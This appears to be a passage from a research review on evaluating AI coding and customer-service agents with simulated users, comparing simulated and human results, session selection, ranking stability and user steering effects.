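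Evaluations should run the same tasks with cooperative and uncooperative simulated users and report both scores. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time with cooperative users and 50% of the time with uncooperative ones. Its overall success rate is 77% if 10% of real users are uncooperative, but 68% if 40% are. When the real share is unknown, a single score that combines both kinds of user depends partly on a made-up proportion.

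### Turning a recording into a task

Few recordings can become replays. Wu and colleagues started with 11,260 sessions, and their three-stage process produced SWE-Together's 109 tasks, a yield of 0.97%. The yield was between 0.8% and 1.3% for each of their four public sources, so one poor source doesn't explain the low figure.

1. Fixed rules remove sessions without several real user messages, changes to code or an identifiable public project, along with those in which the person did most of the coding.

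2. A language model reads a short summary of each remaining session and decides whether the work can run on an isolated machine. It rejects work that mainly depends on live services, private passwords or managing requests on GitHub. A session that merely ends by uploading finished code can stay.

3. An agent restores the project at the right commit, finds out how to install and test it, writes checks, and prepares the instructions for the simulated user.

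This selection changes what the benchmark measures. A team whose agents mostly deploy software or sort bug reports would learn little from the benchmark. The selection also excludes sessions in which the user only wanted an explanation, although explanations are among the most common requests in SWE-chat. Requiring several messages excludes the smoothest sessions, in which the agent did everything after one request.

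For SWE-WhatIf, Kim and colleagues went further and kept only sessions in which the user had pushed back on the agent. They needed this to test how the simulated user reacts to mistakes, but it biases comparisons with the original session in favor of new agents. Suppose an agent commits too early in half of its runs. If the evaluators keep only the recordings with that mistake and run the same agent again, it will avoid the mistake half the time and seem to have improved. Comparisons between new agents don't have this problem, because they all face the same selected sessions.

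Some exclusions are avoidable. In four of the 89 tasks, only the first few turns needed something from outside the project, such as a web page. Kim and colleagues started those replays from a later message and gave the new agent the earlier conversation to read.

### What simulated users still cannot do

None of the five designs lets the simulated user interrupt an agent mid-turn. RealCLI's simulated user can answer a question the agent asks while working, but otherwise it has to wait for the agent to finish. In a replay of the online shop session, the agent would install the scheduling library, and perhaps build the overnight job around it, before the simulated user could object. At the rate seen in SWE-chat, a real user of Claude Code interrupts about once every two sessions of average length.

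Most simulated users can't edit files, but *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found that users made changes in 59.0% of SWE-chat sessions. RealCLI can carry out scripted edits. SWE-Touch goes further by changing the code while the agent being tested is working on it. A separate agent writes a small, plausible but wrong edit to an important part of the code. The researchers check that the tests fail with the edit alone, pass with the correct solution, and fail with both together. When the agent being tested reaches that part of the code, SWE-Touch inserts the edit along with a message from the simulated user, and may do so up to three times.

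On 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, these edits lowered the success rates of nine models by 7.7 points on average. Claude Opus 4.8 lost only 1.8 points, while MiniMax M2.7 lost 13.8 and fell from third place to eighth. In 63.3% of the failed runs, the agent kept the user's conflicting code. Real users often edit code to correct it, so these results don't show how much ordinary edits would change success rates. The change in ranking is still a good reason not to assume that agents that work well alone also cope well with a user who changes the files.

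Simulated users also read far too carefully, whereas people often skim. The simulated user in SWE-WhatIf reads every tool call and its result, and the one in *SWE-INTERACT* inspected the agent's files 332 times in one session. The shop developer never noticed that the new query billed customers who had cancelled, but a simulated user who read every line might have. A replay could then include a correction she would not have made and end with better code than she would have had.

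Simulated users have a harder time checking the finished product. The one in *SWE-Together* works only from text and can't see a misplaced button, although user interface work draws more pushback than most. The one in *SWE-INTERACT* can't run tests, so it couldn't find a broken export the way the shop developer did.

Finally, a simulated user built from a recording can't ask for anything new. If a new agent suggests a useful feature the old one never mentioned, a real developer might ask for it, but SWE-WhatIf's simulated user won't. It also treats anything the original user didn't object to as acceptable, even if that user was quietly unhappy with it. Evaluators can reduce some of these problems by marking the recordings in which the user interrupted, edited files or relied on what was on the screen, and reporting scores with and without those sessions.

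## Testing simulated users against people

Checking a simulated user takes three tests: whether it writes like a person, whether it reacts like one, and whether the evaluation gives the same result as it would with people. A simulated developer might type "don't commit yet" just as the real one would, in lower case and without a full stop, but send it to an agent that has committed nothing. Another might react at exactly the right moment but write a stiff, over-polite version of the message. Either could still lead an evaluation to pick the right agent, as long as its faults affect every agent's score about equally.

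### Passing for human

To test the writing of SWE-Together's simulated user, Wu and colleagues showed four annotators pairs of sessions, one with the real developer and one with the simulated developer, and asked which was real. The pairs came from 52 tasks, each replayed with three agents. In 312 judgments, the annotators took the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time (95% confidence interval 40.5% to 51.6%). Guessing would give 50%, so the result is compatible with annotators who can't tell the difference, but also with annotators who can identify the real developer almost 60% of the time. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater, because an interval of that width assumes 312 independent judgments, and six came from each task.

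Without help, most language models are much easier to tell apart from people. In a similar test in *TRACER* (2026), annotators picked out the human over 98% of the time when the alternative was a general-purpose model. Their accuracy was 61.8% against a model trained to imitate real users, and 49.5% after that model was trained further. SWE-Together's simulated user had no such training, but it works from the original developer's messages.

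A language model may notice differences that people miss. Kim and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna make the same kind of choice between whole sessions, and reported how far its accuracy was from 50%. For SWE-Together's design the distance was 47.8 points, so the judge presumably found the real developer about 98% of the time. For their own design, SWE-WhatIf, it was 24.7 points. The 46% and 98% figures are compatible because the two studies used different models to simulate the user, and Kim and colleagues had told the agents in these replays to repeat the original agent's mistakes. Whether a simulated user can be told apart from a person depends on who is judging and what the session contains.

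Even a perfect result would be little evidence that simulated users react as the real developers would. The annotators could judge whether a message sounded human, but they couldn't know what a particular developer would have said to a different agent. For example, a simulated user who answers "looks good" to broken code sounds human, because people do that too, but the real developer might have responded differently.

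In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then built a simulated twin of each person to repeat the tasks. The twins took about as many turns as the people and largely matched their decisions on whether to buy. But the conversations soon diverged, and only about 2% of the pairs chose the same product. Such twins might be good enough to test whether an assistant leads people to buy something, but they would be useless for testing which products it leads them to choose.

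### The User-Sim Index

In the τ-bench study that had 451 people play customers, Zhou, Sun and colleagues also had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. Three separate groups of people each covered all the tasks, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ from one another. They combined their measurements into the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100:

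index = (style + information + clarification + reaction + 100 × (1 − ECE) + ratings) ÷ 6.

The first four parts compare habits in the user's messages. If a simulated user shows a habit at rate *M* and people show it at rate *H*, the score for that habit is

100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) ÷ (*M* + *H*).

For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the agent's success rate with the simulated user is from its success rate with people. It is the average size of that difference across levels of task difficulty. The last part compares the ratings that simulated users and people give the agent.

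The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

| Part | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 42.3 |
| Amount of information given | 97.9 | 86.6 | 11.3 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 13.5 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 5.9 |
| Agent's success, 100 × (1 − ECE) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 3.8 |
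| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 23.1 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 16.7 |

About two thirds of the total gap comes from style and ratings. An evaluation that checks the final database and ignores the simulated user's opinion, as τ-bench does, may not be much affected by either. GPT-4o had one of the lowest style scores, 31.5, but of the 16 models in the main results, it came closest to matching the agent's success with people. Its ECE was 0.096, compared with 0.081 between groups of people. A designer choosing a simulated user should therefore check its scores on the parts of the index that matter for the planned evaluation, not just its overall index.

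The small gap in reactions is only weak evidence that simulated users react as people do. The researchers counted emotional words, accusations and changes of plan across all of a user's messages, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. DeepSeek's 87.6 means that it used such language about as often as people did, but it could have done so in the wrong places.

In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer typed only those, and later wasn't sure which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and thanked the agent for its help. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight. In another task, the agent looked up the wrong flight reservation. The person repeated "Wrong reservation", but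 GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to the wrong booking. Zhou, Sun and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for agents, with users who cooperate too readily, provide too much information at once and push back too little.

More capable models were not reliably better at playing a customer. The index rose with general ability among OpenAI's models but not consistently in other families. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small, older model, scored 74.7, ahead of GPT-5.1 at 73.5.

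Prompting didn't fix the problem either. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and get frustrated after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and emotional language became rarer. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

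### Pushing back at the right moments

Simulated users can match how often people object more easily than when they object. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, looked at real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed one of the user's beliefs. Simulated users then wrote the next message, and an LLM judge labelled both the real and the simulated reply. The table gives the share of replies that pushed back.

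| What the assistant did | Real users | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user | 20.5% | 27.1% |
| Endorsed the user's view | 8.2% | 27.1% |
| Challenged the user, correctly | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenged the user, incorrectly | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed a correct view | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsed an incorrect view | 12.2% | 58.1% |

People mostly objected when the assistant disagreed with them, while Luna mostly objected when the assistant was wrong. When the assistant endorsed a mistaken view that Luna was supposed to hold, Luna still objected more than half the time. An agent working with such a user gets help catching its errors. In the online shop session, for instance, a simulated developer like this might well have challenged the false explanation about cancelled orders, which the real developer believed.

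Some of this depends on what counts as pushback. After a challenge, Luna often restated its request ("I meant ...") instead of arguing. If all such restatements count as pushback, Luna's rates after challenges and after endorsements differ about as much as people's do. Luna is still sensitive to whether a position is correct, though two language models agreed only moderately on which positions were correct.

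Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 all pushed back more than people did, whereas the simulated customers in the τ-bench study pushed back too little. The models, tasks and definitions differ between the studies, so it isn't safe to assume that every simulated user is too agreeable. Opus 5.5 distinguished challenges from endorsements, but it objected to 43.4% of challenges, about twice the rate of real users. Showing Luna examples of real replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to people's but didn't make it more sensitive to disagreement.

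A simulated user may also be unable to lose interest. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) criticises earlier designs for treating willingness as "a fixed input, not a behavior", and argues that most tests of simulated users measure how they talk rather than what they decide. SWE-WhatIf's simulated user gives up on a request after four turns without progress, but its designers chose that limit, and an impatient developer may leave after one.

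### Reactions in coding sessions

Kim and colleagues devised three tests for simulated users built from recorded coding sessions, and applied them to four designs on 89 tasks.

The first test, *replication*, stops the recording before each of the user's 569 replies and asks the simulated user to write the next message. An LLM judge compares it with the real reply on content and style, giving a score from 0 to 100. In a harder version, the simulated user writes three replies in a row. The second test, *robustness*, repeats this on sessions in which another model has reworded all the messages and merged some.

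The third test, *adaptation*, covers the most important situation in a replay, where a new agent behaves differently from the old one. The researchers listed the actions that the original user had objected to, then replayed each session with one agent told to repeat those actions and another told to avoid them. If the simulated user reacts sensibly, the second agent should have an easier time and get a higher burden-adjusted success. The last column shows how often it did, with ties counting as half.

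| Design | One reply | Three replies | Reworded sessions | Careful agent wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 26.3 | 24.8 | 25.2 | 55.1% |
| Persona, from *SWE-INTERACT* | 35.0 | 31.4 | 33.1 | 50.6% |
| Conditional messages, from SWE-Together | 51.3 | 40.4 | 44.7 | 55.6% |
| Intent model, from SWE-WhatIf | 53.2 | 44.9 | 45.1 | 66.3% |

SWE-Together's design reproduces the recording almost as well as SWE-WhatIf's, but its instructions contain the user's later messages, which makes this easier. When the agent's behaviour changed, the design did little better than those that had reproduced the recording poorly. In a quarter of the tasks, the careful agent met more goals with this simulated user but also received more messages.

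Only SWE-WhatIf's 66.3% was reliably above 50%. The careful agent won 52 tasks, lost 23 and tied the rest. However, the researchers compared each design with 50% and not with the other designs, so SWE-WhatIf's lead over SWE-Together is less certain than its lead over chance. The test also suits a design that turns the user's objections into explicit criteria, and the same team created both the test and the design. Nobody knows what the figure would be with real developers. It needn't be close to 100%, since some of the original objections were probably too minor to affect the result.

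People may be the best judges of their own simulations. Kim and colleagues built simulated versions of 16 people who use coding agents, and showed each of them replays of their own session. Thirteen agreed that the simulated version asked for things and reacted as they would. They marked 49% of its messages as "Sounds like me", 38% as "Partly" and 13% as "Not like me". Three said that it kept insisting on something they would have let go. This kind of check takes few resources and would work equally well for lawyers or accountants.

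### Does the agent succeed as often?

In Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 succeeded on 63.6% of the tasks when people acted as the customers. It did better when most of the general-purpose models played the customer, succeeding on up to 77.8%. It did worse with four models trained to simulate users or to sound human than it did with people. The researchers attribute this to the trained models' difficulty in following complex instructions. One of them sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

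In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller study on τ-bench's shop tasks, with a more varied group of people and GPT-4o as the agent. They first changed only the model that played the customer. GPT-4o succeeded on 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many differences between agents on a leaderboard are smaller than this gap of about 9 points.

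They then recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. They chose these by running every task five times with a simulated customer and picking three tasks at each level of success, from 0% to 100%. The agent's average success rate on them with the simulated customer was therefore 50% by design. With the American participants, it was 45.2%. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on the tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on those where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs. Simulated users thus seemed to make the hardest tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones too easy.

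The first of these errors is partly an effect of how the researchers chose the tasks, because a task that fails all five runs may have done so by chance. If all success probabilities are equally likely beforehand, a task with no successes in five runs has an expected success rate of 1/7, or about 14%, on a sixth run with the same simulated customer. For a task with three successes, the expected rate is 4/7, or about 57%. Chance could therefore explain nearly half of the rise from 0% to 30.8%, but very little of the fall from 60% to 39.0%.

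The average also hid differences between groups. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white participants who spoke Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated average, and 39.4% of the time with Black participants who spoke African American English. Calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second, so even for the first group, the averages matched closely because errors cancelled out. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the simulated customer matched speakers of Indian English and African American English worst, with an error of 18.9 points for each, compared with 13.0 for Standard American English.

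Giving the simulated customer a name and a city from a particular country did not reliably help. It reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points but increased it for Kenyan participants by 8.6.

Both studies found that agents do better on average with general-purpose simulated users than with people, but they don't establish that this happens at every level of difficulty. Seshadri and colleagues found the opposite on the hardest tasks, even allowing for chance, though they had only three tasks at that level. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also grouped tasks by difficulty, but their calibration error adds up the sizes of the differences without showing whether agents did better with simulated users or with people, so it can't confirm or contradict that finding. Because the gap may vary with difficulty, it would be a mistake to correct simulated scores by subtracting a fixed number of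 points.

The human results may also be misleading, because all the participants were playing a role. Seshadri and colleagues labelled 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the user for 62.2% of the failures with people but only 40.0% of those with simulated users. Some real customers do misread, forget and give up halfway, but someone returning their own air purifier knows which one they bought, while a paid participant may overlook that detail in the instructions. Role-playing could therefore make people seem worse at the task than they really are, which would exaggerate how much simulation inflates success rates.

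### Does the best agent stay the best?

An evaluation can get every success rate wrong and still rank the agents correctly. Suppose agents A and B succeed on 60% and 50% of tasks with people. If simulated users add 12 points to both, A still ranks first, with 72% to B's 62%. But if B depends heavily on getting all the information at the start, simulated users who provide it might add 25 points to B's score and only 12 to A's. B would then rank first, with 75% to A's 72%. The two τ-bench studies can't show which case is more common, because each used only one agent to compare simulated users with people.

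Kim and colleagues' comparison with Agent Arena does address rankings, but it covers only five models. They found agreement of 0.80 for SWE-WhatIf, 0.60 for SWE-Together and 0.53 for DeepSWE. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways without ties, and 5 of those orders would score at least 0.80, while 14 would score at least 0.60. A random order would therefore do as well as SWE-WhatIf about 4% of the time and as well as SWE-Together about 12% of the time.

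The difference between 0.80 and 0.60 also depends on only a few tasks. Both of SWE-Together's disagreements with Agent Arena come from placing Kimi K3 second, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Kimi's leads over them were 1.8 and 2.7 percentage points, or two to three tasks out of 109. If Kimi had done slightly worse, SWE-Together would have matched Agent Arena's order at least as well as SWE-WhatIf did. The result is encouraging for simulated users in general, but it can't show which design ranks agents best.

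Some evidence from outside programming is favourable. *SimulatorArena* (2025) covers 909 conversations about maths tutoring and writing documents. Its best simulated users were given profiles of real people's backgrounds and writing habits. The ratings these simulated users gave the assistants had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with people's ratings. Writing documents is closer to most office work than cancelling flights is, though the assistants in that study date from 2025 or earlier.

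### Planting faults in the simulated user

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined whether tests of simulated users would detect a bad one. They introduced ten faults into a working simulated user, one at a time, and checked whether the scores fell. One fault made it approve broken work, another made it pursue a different goal, and a third made it favour a particular agent.

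The measures from three earlier studies, including *SimulatorArena* and *SWE-Together*, each detected only five or six of the ten faults. None detected the favouritism, even though it changed the agents' ranks. Their combined scores were even better for the users who approved broken work. The researchers' own measures detected all ten faults, which is unsurprising because the researchers chose both the faults and the measures. However, their measures of group behaviour detected the approval of broken work only when it affected all of the sessions, and missed it when it affected half.

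The original simulated user wrote more messages than real people do, so forcing it to stop early made its sessions closer in length to theirs. A score based on session length would therefore have rewarded the simulated user for the fault of leaving before checking the work.

Researchers compared six simulated users, including their own, on 351 real sessions and found that none was best at everything. The one from *SimulatorArena* ranked agents most like the ranking based on real users' reactions, while the researchers' own behaved most like real people. It is therefore risky to assume that the simulated user with the most realistic behaviour will also rank agents most accurately.

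### What a simulated result supports

A good score with a simulated user shows that the agent can work with that simulated user. That is enough for many purposes, such as finding bugs or checking that a new version is no worse than the last. If the same agent scores best with several different simulated users, the result probably doesn't depend on the quirks of one model. But the simulated users may still share a fault, such as giving too much information at the start, and running more simulations with them won't reveal it.

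Evaluators need evidence from people to support claims about how often people will succeed, how much effort they will spend, or whether the agent serves different groups equally well. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and having people complete a smaller set of tasks. A minimal version of this check could work as follows.

1. Choose at least three agents, including the two leaders and one that did clearly worse. With a single agent, the check can't show whether the ranking holds.

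2. Choose easy and hard tasks from each kind of work, using one set of simulated runs to judge their difficulty and a separate set for the comparison. Otherwise the hardest tasks will seem to improve with people partly by chance.

3. Recruit people who resemble the intended users, and let them bring their own tasks where possible. Assign agents at random, and don't let anyone do the same task twice.

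4. Show some of the participants a simulated version of themselves and ask which messages they would not have sent.

5. For each agent, subtract the success rate with people from the rate with simulated users. Do the same for the user's effort.

Suppose three agents score 80%, 74% and 60% with simulated users and 70%, 65% and 49% with people. The simulated scores are too high by 10, 9 and 11 points, but they rank the agents in the same order. If the third agent had scored 68% with people, it would have ranked second. In that case, the evaluators should not publish the simulated ranking without the human results beside it.

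## Separating the model's work from the user's steering

The online shop developer's first message left the agent to find out why the export was slow. If she had instead written, "The invoice export makes a separate database call for every invoice. Merge them," the agent would have had an easy job, and the session would probably have gone well. A success rate counts both sessions equally, although only the first tests whether the agent can diagnose a slow export.

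### Ideas and rescues from the user

Users make many of the decisions in real sessions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A high success rate in these sessions is therefore mostly evidence that Claude can carry out users' plans.

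The model also rated how much each user seemed to know about the task, from novice to expert. An accountant who has never used Python could count as an expert by telling Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce. A session counted as a verified success if the model judged that the user got what they wanted and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher had them in 28% to 33%.

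Skilled users also rescue more failing sessions. When a session ran into trouble, such as a failed test or repeated attempts at the same thing, experts reached verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Novices abandoned 19% of troubled sessions with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. An evaluation that used only expert testers would credit these recoveries to the agent.

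Some of the gap may come from how Anthropic measured it. Expertise was judged partly by what the user asked Claude to verify, so a user who asks for tests is more likely to be rated an expert. Those tests, when they pass, also count as hard evidence of success. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was about as wide for at least partial success, which doesn't require hard evidence (77% for novices and 91% to 92% for intermediate users and above). The comparison adjusts for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and the user's broad occupation, but not for the model, so experts may also have done better because they used stronger models.

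### Users who choose their model

If experts prefer one model, its success rate will partly reflect their skill. Suppose model X succeeds in 90% of sessions with experts and 50% with novices, while model Y succeeds in 95% and 60%. If experts run 80% of X's sessions and 20% of Y's, and novices run the rest, X's overall success rate is 82% and Y's is 67%, even though Y does better with both groups.

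| Model | Success with experts | Success with novices | Sessions run by experts | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 50% | 80% | 82% |
| Y | 95% | 60% | 20% | 67% |

Y does better than X with both experts and novices but scores 15 points lower overall, just as a strong model can look weak when it gets most of the hard jobs. With equal numbers of experts and novices, X would score 70% and Y 77.5%. Collecting more sessions wouldn't correct this, because the mix of users would stay the same.

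Real users sort themselves this way. According to The Decoder, 55% of paying Claude users choose Opus, the most capable option, for coding, compared with 45% for educational tasks. In its March report on Claude use, Anthropic (2026) found that more experienced users attempted higher-value tasks and were more likely to get successful responses. The Decoder puts the difference in success at about 5 percentage points, or 3 after controlling for the task and 4 with a fuller set of controls, so the choice of task explains only part of it.

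The rest may not be skill that people gained through practice. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) followed users of Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chat assistant, and found that the most active ones completed more tasks than less active users from their first conversations onwards. The difference in behaviour between these groups was much larger than the change in the most active users' behaviour over time. Adjusting for how long people have used a model would therefore miss most of these differences.

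An evaluator can reweight X's and Y's results to the same mix of users, as in the 70% and 77.5% above. But this works only if the evaluator can tell experts from novices without looking at how the session went. If people seem expert partly because the agent did well, the labels partly reflect the agent's performance.

### Users who adapt to their model

Users also learn what a model can do and write their requests accordingly. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured this with image models in December 2023. They randomly assigned 1,893 people to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with automatic rewriting of requests. Each person had to reproduce a picture as closely as possible, making at least ten attempts.

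People with DALL-E 3 got closer to the picture. To find out why, the researchers took the requests that people had written for DALL-E 2 and ran them on DALL-E 3. If Q(model, requests) is the average similarity to the picture, the total improvement splits into two parts:

[Q(new, old) − Q(old, old)] + [Q(new, new) − Q(new, old)].

Changing only the model accounted for 51% of the total gain, and people writing different requests accounted for the other 49%. A benchmark that replayed the old requests would have missed almost half of the improvement. Automatically rewriting requests erased 58% of the improvement, so a harness that edits the user's requests can also hide what a model can do.

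The 51% attributed to DALL-E 3 depends on changing the model before the requests. If the new requests made almost no difference on the old model, changing the requests first would attribute nearly all of the improvement to the model.

People at work may adapt less than these participants, who made repeated attempts at one picture with a cash bonus for the best results. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found only small changes in people's everyday use of chat assistants over time. But slow adaptation is also a problem for experiments, because people may have learned from an old model not to ask for certain things (Li, 2026, *When Both Sides Adapt*). If they don't ask the new model either, an experiment won't show that it can do them.

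### Leaks from the simulated user and the marking goals

A simulated user who knows the full specification can give an agent more help than a real user would, either by stating every requirement at the start or by criticizing the work in detail. *SWE-INTERACT* attributes better final results with GPT 5.5 as the simulated user to its more thorough criticism and to the agent having all the requirements by the end. Changing only the simulated user raised Opus 4.8's score by 8 points, though not every agent gained.

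For RealCLI, Liu and colleagues tell their simulated user to "deliver the spec, not the answer". The simulated user may explain what a report has to contain, for example, but may not say that the agent's report is wrong. In the four Claude Code configurations with published audits, the simulated user disclosed nothing early in 97% to 100% of the runs. Kimi K3 scored 8.9 points higher with the simulated user than without, and Hy3 scored 7.9 points lower. Both had little or no early disclosure, so leaks are unlikely to explain the difference.

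Real users often tell an agent that its work is wrong, so this rule suits a test of the agent's own ability better than a test of what a person and an agent achieve together.

The marking goals can favour the old agent in a replay. In the original session at the shop, the agent merged all the database calls into one. If the goal is "the export makes one database call", a new agent that makes the export just as fast with two calls will fail. Kim and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring every goal to cite the user's messages and leaving out anything the old agent did on its own initiative.

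Their approach may still miss a less obvious form of the problem. In their help-text session, the user asked for a hint only because the old agent's review had suggested one. A list of goals drawn from the user's messages could include the hint. A new agent whose review didn't suggest it would then be marked as missing that goal, even though the simulated user never asked for it. This might be one reason the five models met only 43% to 55% of the goals on tasks with event-dependent requests, compared with 64% to 72% on the others. Scoring the goals that the simulated user raised separately from the full list would show how much difference this makes.

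### Assigning models at random

Random assignment solves the problem of experts choosing model X, because both models get about the same mix of users and opening requests. It can't keep later requests the same, because they depend on what the model did earlier in the session.

Li gives an example in which a better model loses a fair experiment. Two models each get 100 users, who all start by asking for a routine work e-mail. Both models write a usable draft 90% of the time, and users who get an unusable draft leave. The old model's usable drafts are mostly generic, and its users mostly ask for another routine e-mail. The new model's usable drafts are mostly excellent, so its users move on to a difficult e-mail, such as one raising a concern about their team's direction.

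| | Success on routine e-mails | Success on difficult e-mails | Second requests | Success on second requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 30% | 80 routine, 10 difficult | 83.3% |
| New model | 90% | 70% | 10 routine, 80 difficult | 72.2% |

Over both rounds, the old model averages 86.7% and the new one 81.1%, but the new model does better when both are given the same second requests. On the old model's second requests, the new model would have succeeded 87.8% of the time, 4 points above the old model. On the new model's second requests, the old model would have succeeded 36.7% of the time, 36 points below the new model.

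Comparing models on fixed requests shows which one handles the same work better, while a live experiment shows how well people do with the requests each model leads them to make. A company could raise its success rate in a live experiment by discouraging users from trying hard tasks, so the results should include which tasks people attempted as well as how many succeeded.

Agent Arena draws a model at random for each session, so people have little chance to form habits around one model across sessions. They can still adapt within a session, and Arena reports that after seeing the first response, users take back control far more often than they hand over more of it. Some of that steering is a reaction to the model. That part belongs in the result, and random assignment leaves it there.

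Random assignment is less reliable with simulated users. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that an experiment on simulated users is really an observational study. In one of its tests, an agent talks positively or negatively about a book, and the simulated user rates how likely they are to read it. If the language model plays a keener reader in one version than in the other, the agent isn't the only cause of the difference in ratings. The evaluator then has to adjust for the kind of person the model was playing, much as in an observational study.

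### Keeping the user or the transcript the same

Having the same people use both models removes differences in skill between groups, but what they learn from the first model may affect how they use the second. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined this with 246 people who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. People who switch bring habits from the old model, but they may also experiment with the new one.

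The usual precaution is to have half the people start with each model. This cancels out the effects of practice if they are equal in both directions. Suppose the true success rate is 70% for model X and 75% for model Y. If people who start with X pick up habits that lower their success rate with Y by 6 points, while people who start with Y pick up nothing that affects X, Y's average falls to 72% and its measured lead shrinks from 5 points to 2. Comparing only the first model each person used avoids this, but loses the advantage of having the same people use both. Using a different task for each model is also important, because someone who has already diagnosed a slow export knows the cause the second time.

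Branching keeps both the user and the earlier conversation the same. The evaluator copies a transcript up to a certain message and has several models continue from there. This removes any difference in what the user said before that point, but all the models inherit the earlier model's work.

Branching only from one model's transcripts can hide much of the difference between models. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) swapped models partway through a series of sessions. On a web shopping task, Qwen3.5-4B scored nearly 50 points below the larger Qwen3.5-27B when each had its own history. When the small model took over the large one's history, its score rose by about 35 points. An evaluator who branched only from the large model's transcripts might conclude that the two were almost equally good. Branching from the first message, and from transcripts by several models, would show whether the result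 depends on the history.

Kim and colleagues used branching to let people compare agents on their own work. Each of the 16 people who judged simulated versions of themselves also saw three agents continue one of their own recorded sessions from the same message. They predicted how the agents would rank, read the replays without knowing which agent was which, and then ranked the agents again. Fourteen changed their ranking, and ten changed their first choice. Six of the seven Claude Code users had expected Claude Opus 5.5 to come first, but only three ranked it first afterwards.

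These changes are about what chance would produce. Three agents can be ranked in six ways, so random second rankings would have differed from the first for about 13 of the 16 people and changed the first choice for about 11. Perhaps an agent's reputation is a poor guide to how well it will do someone's own work. Or perhaps the replays, which lasted at most three turns in partly reconstructed projects, gave people too little to judge by. Asking them to rank the same agents on a second session would help to separate these explanations. Still, 12 of the 16 concluded that a smaller, cheaper model was good enough for their session, which is useful if it replicates.

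For six participants, the replays started from a message objecting to the old agent's work, so the new agents received a correction for a mistake they hadn't made. This is a fair way to test how agents recover from a mistake, but it can't show whether they would have made it.

### Running each task with and without a user

RealCLI measures the effect of a user more directly. It gives agents the same 101 tasks under two conditions, one with full instructions and one with a scripted user. Across all 33 combinations of model and harness, Liu and colleagues' results average 46.8% without the user and 47.0% with the user. The average rose by 3.4 points with the user in the Codex harness and fell slightly in the other two. Individual models' scores changed much more, as these Codex results show.

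| Model | Full instructions | Scripted user |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 45.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.5% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.5% | 49.5% |
| Hy3 | 35.6% | 27.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol beat Qwen3.8 Max by 13 points when working alone but lost by almost 12 points when working with the user. A team that chose between them based on only one of these results could easily pick the wrong model.

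In the Claude Code harness, 17.9% of runs changed from failure to success when a user was added, and 18.5% changed from success to failure. Liu and colleagues conclude that interaction changes which tasks succeed. It probably does, but agents' results also vary between identical runs. If half the tasks had a 25% chance of success and the other half 75%, with or without a user, 37.5% of the pairs would differ by luck alone. In SWE-Together, where every agent attempted each task twice under the same conditions, about 20% to 38% of the tasks had one pass and one failure, depending on the model. To isolate the user's effect, an evaluator needs to run each version at least twice and subtract the changes that occur between runs without a user.

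Some of the losses came from forgetting. Agents followed 98.8% of successive changes to the requirements, but they kept to earlier constraints in only 54.4% of cases and handled conflicting instructions correctly in 29.3%. The gains were mostly in tasks such as data analysis, where a later message could draw the agent's attention to a condition it had overlooked.

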